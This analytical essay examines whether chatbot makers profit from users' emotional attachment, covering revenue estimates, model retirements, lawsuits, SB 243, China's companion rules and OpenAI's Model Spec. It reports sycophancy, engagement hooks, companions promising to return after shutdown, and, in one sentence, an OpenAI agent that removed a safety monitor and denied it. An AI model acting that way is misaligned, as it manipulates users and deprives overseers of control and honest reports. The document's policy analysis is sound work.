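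The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* reports that about one conversation in 1,200 showed attachment of this kind, and one in 2,500 showed reliance and dependency. Vulnerability, the most common of the four factors, appeared in one in 300. These rates probably miss people who are fond of Claude but don't say so and use it mainly for work, because their conversations would look like anyone else's.

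The share of conversations that show attachment can also differ from the share of users who are attached. Suppose every user has ten conversations a week. If attached users show attachment in all ten, one conversation in 1,200 means one user in 1,200 is attached. If they show it in only one of the ten, it means one user in 120 is. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users, or about one in 670, show heightened attachment is between these two figures.

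Estimating revenue from conversations is even harder. One dollar in 1,200 of Anthropic's half-year revenue would be about $14 million, but this assumes that every conversation earns the same amount. The real figure is likely to be lower, because a business that runs coding agents all day pays far more than someone who chats in the evening. But the estimate could also be too low, because an attached subscriber might stay for years and most of their conversations would not be counted as emotional.

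### Why accounts don't isolate revenue from attachment

Accounting rules classify revenue by what a company sold, not by why the customer bought it. MiniMax spreads a subscription fee over the months it covers and records advertising revenue when a user views or clicks on an ad. It records a subscription the same way whether the subscriber loves a character or is using it to write a novel.

MiniMax's accounting for virtual items comes closest to measuring attachment. When a user buys an item that isn't used up, the company spreads the revenue over the estimated time that its paying users remain active. But that estimate is an average for all paying users, and it reflects habit and entertainment as well as attachment.

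Some revenue from attachment also appears in company accounts as sales to businesses and developers. When a developer builds a companion app on MiniMax's models, for example, the fees the developer pays for processing text fall into this category, even if the app's users are deeply attached to its characters. MiniMax requires only basic contact details from these customers and admits that it can't reliably tell individual developers from companies, so it may not know how many of them sell companionship.

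To measure how much revenue comes from attachment to a character's personality, a company would have to change only that personality and count how many subscribers canceled. It would have little reason to publish the result, because regulators and customers would learn how much it earns from people who find it hard to leave.

### An estimate for Talkie

According to its accounts, Talkie earned $18.8 million in the first nine months of 2025, or 35% of MiniMax's revenue. Users' attachment can account for at most that amount. A more realistic estimate requires assumptions about how much of users' payments comes from attached users, how much of the advertising revenue comes from them, and how much of that money would disappear if they enjoyed the app without being attached.

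| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached users' share of payments | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Attached users' share of advertising revenue | 7% | 20% | 50% |
| Portion lost without attachment | half | half | all |
| Revenue from attachment over nine months | $0.8m | $3.0m | $12.4m |
| Share of MiniMax's revenue | 1.4% | 5.6% | 23% |

The low figure for advertising is based on the assumption that only the heaviest 1% of users are attached. On the companion platform OpenCharacter, that group spent six to eight times as long in the app as the average user, so it would account for 6% to 8% of all viewing time. The other percentages are guesses, because MiniMax doesn't publish how much different users spend. The high case is hard to believe because the app's typical paying user spends $5 in nine months.

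In the middle estimate, attachment brought in $3 million, which would leave a gross profit of about $140,000 at the average margin for MiniMax's consumer products. If Talkie's monthly revenue has stayed the same, the middle estimate falls to 1.7% of MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2026. Attachment probably matters little to the company's income now, though it may once have mattered a good deal.

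### Whether a small share can influence decisions

Several Chinese companies decided that companion apps did not earn enough to continue. KrASIA reports that StepFun essentially shut down its app Maopaoya by December 2024 because of poor results. Zhipu AI's AiU and Moonshot AI's virtual pet app Ohai also closed, because of trouble with regulators or weak revenue. Each app presumably had some devoted users, but too few to keep it open. A practitioner whose team had built one of the most popular companion apps told 36Kr that they had been "sidelined."

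In August 2025, by contrast, protests led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back in about a day, even though the model's remaining users were probably a small minority of subscribers. One reason is that complaints arrive long before reliable cancellation figures. In the first days after a change, a company can't tell whether a thousand angry posts reflect the views of only the people who wrote them or of a million other users too, and it may give in to be safe. By January 2026, OpenAI knew how few people chose the model, and a threat of mass cancellation no longer changed its plans.

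The cost of satisfying these users matters as much as their number. A small group may not bring in enough to pay for an app or an old model version, but leaving a trait in the default model costs almost nothing. If making a chatbot less flattering drove away 0.2% of 50 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, the company would lose $2 million a month. If nobody had measured the benefit of less flattery, the people deciding might have only that figure to consider. By the same reasoning, though, the company would have grounds to remove the flattery if it annoyed slightly more subscribers than it pleased. A small group can determine the decision only when the other considerations are weak or roughly balanced.

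Attached users can also help a company raise money and improve its products, even if they pay it little or nothing. MiniMax spent $180.3 million on research in the first nine months of 2025, more than three times its revenue, so it relied on investors to fund its work. It presented its growth in monthly users to investors as a sign of progress, and attributed much of that growth to the appeal of Talkie, its app for talking to characters. It also told investors that its users provide "valuable feedback" for improving its products.

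## Costs, lawsuits, rules and commitments that push the other way

A company has a financial reason to keep a misaligned trait only if revenue from attached users exceeds what the trait costs. Many of companies' costs have little to do with everyday flattery. An old model is expensive to run even if nothing is wrong with it, and lawsuits mostly concern rare disasters.

### The cost of running an old version

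A company has to load a model onto expensive chips to run it, and a server loaded with one version normally can't answer requests for another. A popular model keeps its servers busy, but an old version with few users still needs enough servers to cover breakdowns and busy hours, so much of their capacity sits idle.

Suppose a server costs $15,000 a month and handles 10,000 subscribers, and a company needs at least 20 servers to run any version reliably. These figures are invented. The new model is popular enough to fill its servers, so it costs $1.50 a month per subscriber. The table shows how much more the company pays to keep people on the old version.

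| Subscribers using the old version | Cost of its 20 servers | Cost of serving them with the new model | Extra cost per subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| 100,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 | $1.50 |
| 50,000 | $300,000 | $75,000 | $4.50 |
| 10,000 | $300,000 | $15,000 | $28.50 |

In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to retire a version, keeping it was worth up to $4.50 a month per attached subscriber. At that value, the company should keep the version if it has 100,000 attached subscribers, but retire it if it has only 10,000. An old version can become unprofitable because some of its users leave, even if the rest remain just as attached.

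OpenAI gives a similar reason for its retirements. In May 2026 it announced it would remove GPT-4.5 and another old model, o3, from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), few people used them, and the company wanted to "better serve our newer, most capable models". But OpenAI doesn't publish what each model costs to run, and cost is unlikely to be the whole explanation for GPT-4o, because the company kept running several versions of it for software developers after removing it from ChatGPT. Developers pay for the amount of text they process, though, so GPT-4o may have been profitable to offer them even if it wasn't on a flat-rate plan.

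These costs do little to discourage flattery in a new default model, because a flattering reply takes about as much computing as an honest one of the same length. They matter more for traits that prolong conversations, because the company has to generate more replies and a flat-rate subscriber pays nothing extra for them.

In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". These phrases resemble the hooks that kept people chatting longest after they said goodbye in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. OpenAI didn't explain the change in its notes, and may have made it because the teasers annoyed people, cost money or seemed manipulative. Reducing phrasing that probably increased use is evidence against the fifth premise, although the phrasing had already reached a widely used model.

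### Lawsuits

Plaintiffs have sued over GPT-4o and Character.AI. According to the law firm ZwillGen, several suits allege that chatbots facilitated suicide, fostered dependency or put engagement ahead of safety. The last allegation resembles the argument about revenue, but plaintiffs must connect it to a particular injury.

A few successful lawsuits could outweigh the income from a misaligned trait. In the earlier example, flattery that kept 0.2% of subscribers was worth $2 million a month, or $24 million a year. If each suit cost the company $5 million in damages and fees (an invented figure), five a year would cancel the gain. By the earlier middle estimate from MiniMax's accounts, one such suit would cost the owner of a companion app like Talkie more than 25 years of its gross profit from attachment. Liability is a weaker threat to the smallest developers, such as Seewa AI, which has revenue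 of about $100 a month and would have almost nothing to pay a plaintiff with.

Lawsuits are a poor way to discourage ordinary flattery. Nobody could plausibly sue over the slight loss of social satisfaction that Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found, even if the total harm across millions of users were large. Liability therefore encourages companies to first improve how their chatbots respond to suicidal or delusional users, which they can do without changing how much the chatbots flatter everyone else.

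OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%. The company was facing lawsuits over GPT-4o around this time, but the timing doesn't establish that the lawsuits led to the update.

Liability can also discourage companies from testing their models for faults. Georgetown Law lists questions OpenAI has not answered about its sycophantic April 2025 update, including what its internal documents show about the risks it knew of. A company that tests for sycophancy, gets a bad result and releases the model anyway creates evidence for a future plaintiff. If it never runs the test, it has less to disclose. Courts could counter this by treating a failure to test as negligence, and lawmakers could require tests.

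### Bad publicity and business customers

Publicity can change a company's plans faster than a lawsuit, as it did after the April 2025 update, but only if people notice the flattery. Georgetown Law reports that experts worry chatbots will develop more skillful sycophancy that is harder to detect. Bad publicity could even encourage this, because it hurts companies whose chatbots praise absurd ideas but not those whose chatbots are slightly too kind about mediocre ones.

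Business customers have a more direct reason to want honesty. If an assistant approves faulty code, a programmer has to find the fault later, and the programmer's employer pays for the delay. Business customers now bring in most of the revenue at companies such as MiniMax, so a developer that sold everyone the same model with the same personality would lose more from flattery than it gained.

This pressure weakens if the developer can separate the two markets, for example by using a system prompt to make only the consumer product warmer. Some business customers also run companion apps and want an affectionate character. OpenAI (2025) gave developers broad latitude in its rules because, it said, those who imposed "overly restrictive rules on end users" would be less competitive. This kind of competition discourages strictness, but it won't discourage flattery if users enjoy it.

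### American laws and inquiries

An earlier draft of SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, would have directly restricted efforts to increase engagement. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the draft required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". It also required regular outside audits, with a published summary of the findings. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill.

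California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), which the governor signed that October, requires every operator to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual images. The law has no rule against flattery, emotional dependence or pleading with a user who wants to leave.

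The law covers chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, but exempts those used only for tasks such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT does much more than that, so it probably counts as a companion chatbot. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a company failed to give 5,000 minors the reminders and each proved an injury from one violation, it would owe at least $5 million. A company that followed the other rules would owe nothing under this law for making an adult dependent on a flattering companion.

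From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they follow. These reports could show how many people use a chatbot while in crisis, but they won't include retention, spending or rates of flattery, because the law explicitly limits them to the listed items.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists California's SB 243 and New York's S-3008C among the first companion chatbot laws, and describes SB 243 as the first with protections specifically for minors. This emphasis is easy to defend politically, since few people object to protecting children. But those protections don't cover most of the customers relevant to the revenue argument, who are adults paying for a personality they like.

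The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began a study of companion chatbots in 2025 that included questions about how companies make money from engagement. It also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The agency can use an inquiry to demand documents that companies don't publish, although an inquiry doesn't forbid anything. The most useful documents would be the results of A/B tests in which a less flattering version lost subscribers, and records of which version the company then released.

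### China's measures and the shutdowns

China has gone further than California by regulating dependence itself. TechRadar's *Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful* quotes rules in force since July 15, 2026, under which AI tools may not "excessively cater to users" or "induce emotional dependence or addiction". The first phrase describes sycophancy fairly well. The rules also prohibit AI tools from damaging users' real relationships and require companion services to undergo safety evaluations.

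The blogger rawveg writes in *The Grief Nobody Counted* that five government agencies issued the measures on April 10, and that they apply to services offering sustained emotional interaction but not to tools for work, education or research. Providers must detect distress, remind people that they are talking to a machine and prompt them to take a break after two hours. Minors are not allowed to have virtual partners.

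None of this bans companions for adults, yet at least two large platforms removed user-made companions altogether. One likely reason is that nobody can say exactly when a chatbot caters to someone "excessively". A company has to defend each companion it keeps to a regulator, and it loses little by removing them if they earn as little as Talkie does. Companies may also have had other reasons, such as the cost of the safety evaluations.

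China's measures are the best evidence that a rule can outweigh revenue from attachment. Some platforms shut their companions down, and users lost the warmth, humor and shared history along with any misaligned traits. The measures did not produce companions that were just as warm but less flattering. A narrower rule, such as a ban on replies that discourage users from leaving, might have avoided this loss, and inspectors can test for such replies.

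The shutdowns also hurt people. The same post retells an interview by the news site Rest of World with Bagel Su, a 21-year-old student who had had a companion on Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, for more than a year. Su knew the shutdown date in advance and cried every day during the final week. The companion's messages told her that it wanted her to move on but would find a way to come back.

### What companies promise

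Companies' own rules are more specific about dependence than California's law. In October 2025 OpenAI added a rule called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, forbidding any relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". In one example, a user confesses romantic feelings to the model. The model may answer warmly that the feelings are fine if they don't cause the user to withdraw from life, but it may not claim a special connection or suggest that it understands the user better than other people do.

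OpenAI gave this rule its highest level of authority, so neither users nor outside developers could switch it off. On paper, it covered both ChatGPT and companion apps built on OpenAI's models. The rule allowed companionship in general, and a user could still become deeply attached to a model that always followed it.

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is organized around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that one of them, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". A chatbot that cultivated dependence would violate this value, but a chatbot might also violate it by refusing to be a companion to an adult who had thought about it and wanted one.

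OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) ("OpenAI's Model Spec now regulates remembering"), style should instead depend more on users' preferences. Mowshowitz objects that the company removed or reduced sections on loving humanity and being curious, which he considers more than matters of style. This matters for attachment because a model's personality includes values as well as tone. If users' preferences determine more of the personality, preventing flattery depends more on the ban on telling people what they want to hear.

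The new rules on memory discourage the model from using everything it knows about a person, which also matters for attached users. KIberblick reports that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization. By that standard, a companion that remembers a user's divorce may mention it kindly, but should not praise a bad investment because it remembers that the user is fragile.

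The test in Anthropic's constitution is whether a person would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on Claude. OpenAI's rule about real-world ties concerns the effect on a user's other relationships, which is easier to observe. Anthropic's test covers more cases, including a user who has many friends but has stopped trusting their own judgment.

Published rules make misaligned traits somewhat riskier for a company because critics can hold it to those rules. Georgetown Law, for example, compares the April 2025 update with OpenAI's instruction not to be sycophantic. But OpenAI is free to weaken a rule that drives away too many subscribers. It updated the Model Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026.

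### Whether outsiders can check

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that their models don't always follow their rules. Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Model Spec, and the company admitted the same about the October 2025 version. Anthropic published its own measurements of Claude's sycophancy, which Willison quotes. These admissions count in the companies' favor, since outsiders couldn't have produced Anthropic's figures without access to its users' conversations.

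OpenAI has released prompts for testing whether a model follows its Model Spec, and Georgetown Law lists two public collections of sycophancy tests. Anyone can use these to compare a model with its predecessor. But the tests usually start with no saved history, whereas an attached user has months of it and may have chosen a warm personality in the settings. The tests could therefore miss the flattery that attached users receive, which matters most to the argument about revenue.

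KIberblick suggests that users ask the model why it personalized an answer, because the Model Spec requires an honest explanation. This check is weak because a model that breaks one rule may also break the rule about explaining itself. According to Constantin, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

It is even harder to check how a company chooses between models, including whether OpenAI keeps its promise to block those that behave badly. Georgetown Law found in July 2025 that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes for sycophancy or arranged for anyone to verify them. Any improvement in its record since then could be due to good intentions, lawsuits or users who happened to prefer the more honest version.

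### Remedies that make leaving easier

Some proposals would make it harder for companies to charge for attachment by reducing what users lose when they leave. One would require companies to let users export their companion's saved memories and description, which would mainly help users attached to the past they share with the companion.

In the earlier two-period example, the customer paid $20 in the first year and $100 in the second. If exports reduced the switching cost from $40 to $15, the prices would be $45 and $75. The total would still be $120, but attached users would pay less and newcomers would pay more. This would be fairer, because attached users would pay for less of the newcomers' discount.

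Exporting a companion to another app would not remove a misaligned trait and might help it spread, since a description of a jealous, needy companion would work there too. If customers could switch easily, rivals might also compete to be the most pleasing, and the more flattering chatbot could win a short trial.

Releasing a retired model's weights would go further, because it would also help people attached to the personality itself. Competition between providers would push the price of using the model toward the cost of running it. The original developer's newer models might also improve if the most devoted users of the old personality left for other providers, because their complaints and ratings would no longer influence the choice of the next default model.

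The objection to publishing GPT-4o's weights is that its misaligned trait would remain in use permanently. OpenAI could send sensitive conversations to another model while it controlled GPT-4o, but someone running the weights at home could leave out that protection. Far fewer people would probably run the model this way than used it when it was free and the default, which would limit the danger, but they might include some of the people it harmed most. For a model with a serious known fault, preserving the weights without publishing them is safer.

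### Remedies that change how companies choose models

The fourth premise is that choosing models by retention favors misaligned traits. If that is true, it is a reason to keep growth measures out of launch decisions. A team could decide whether a model's behavior is acceptable before seeing any retention or revenue figures, and could have the power to block a release. This might have stopped the sycophantic update of April 2025.

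A company can still choose the most flattering version that a limit on flattery allows. Suppose five candidate models flatter users in 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 12% of conversations, and users return more often to the more flattering ones. A limit of 10% removes only the last candidate. If the company then picks the remaining model with the highest return rate, it will release the one that flatters users in 8% of conversations. The limit therefore has to be low enough that any version below it would be acceptable.

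Separation at launch also comes too late if users' approval has already influenced the training. Companies would also need to control how much ratings count in the reward signal. They could not reasonably ignore users altogether, since people also leave chatbots that are slow, curt or wrong. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company shortened one model's thinking time in January 2026 after finding that users preferred faster answers. This is ordinary product design, and forbidding it would make chatbots worse.

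Requiring companies to publish sycophancy tests would strengthen the pressures in the fifth premise, because business customers and journalists could compare models before an embarrassing failure. OpenAI's addendum on distress is a partial precedent, since it includes tests for emotional reliance. But developers can train a model to pass any published test, and standard tests failed to reveal the manipulation in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Auditors could reduce these problems by keeping some of their questions secret and giving their test accounts a long history with the chatbot.

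The third premise is that some traits that create attachment are misaligned. The technical remedy is to train models to correct people kindly instead of flattering them. If users stayed as satisfied without the flattery, the company would lose no income by dropping it. Only this remedy would let attached users keep most of what they love, although it might not satisfy those who insist on one particular version.

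### Notice and the harm of abrupt removal

Giving users notice before retiring a model makes retirement less cruel and therefore easier to carry out, though the incentive to keep the model remains. OpenAI gave individual subscribers 90 days' notice for o3, 30 for GPT-4.5 and, in 2026, 15 for GPT-4o, the model whose loss users had protested most.

If a model is harmful, longer notice exposes users to it for longer. Suppose 400,000 people were using GPT-4o each day when OpenAI announced its retirement, which is within the range estimated earlier. If 0.07% of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT's users overall, that would be about 280 people. With 90 days' notice, they would have had access to the model for 75 more days. Some would have come to no harm, but others might have been drawn to GPT-4o because it encouraged their beliefs.

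The distress of Replika's users in 2023 suggests that abrupt removal harms people too. Someone who relies on a companion during a crisis could be in more danger once it disappears. Supporters of advance notice can also point out that a company has often had months to find a fault, so it can rarely claim that waiting a few more weeks would be an emergency.

A company can reduce both harms by closing a flawed model to new users, announcing a firm end date and sending sensitive conversations to a safer model until then. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, it set no end date, which left attached users unprepared to lose the model.

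Companies could have handled the Chinese shutdowns better. They had 96 days between the publication of the measures and the date they took effect, but according to rawveg, users had only ten days' notice. With a longer notice period, companies could have offered exports and directed distressed users to human help. They could also have stopped the companions from promising to come back after the shutdown.
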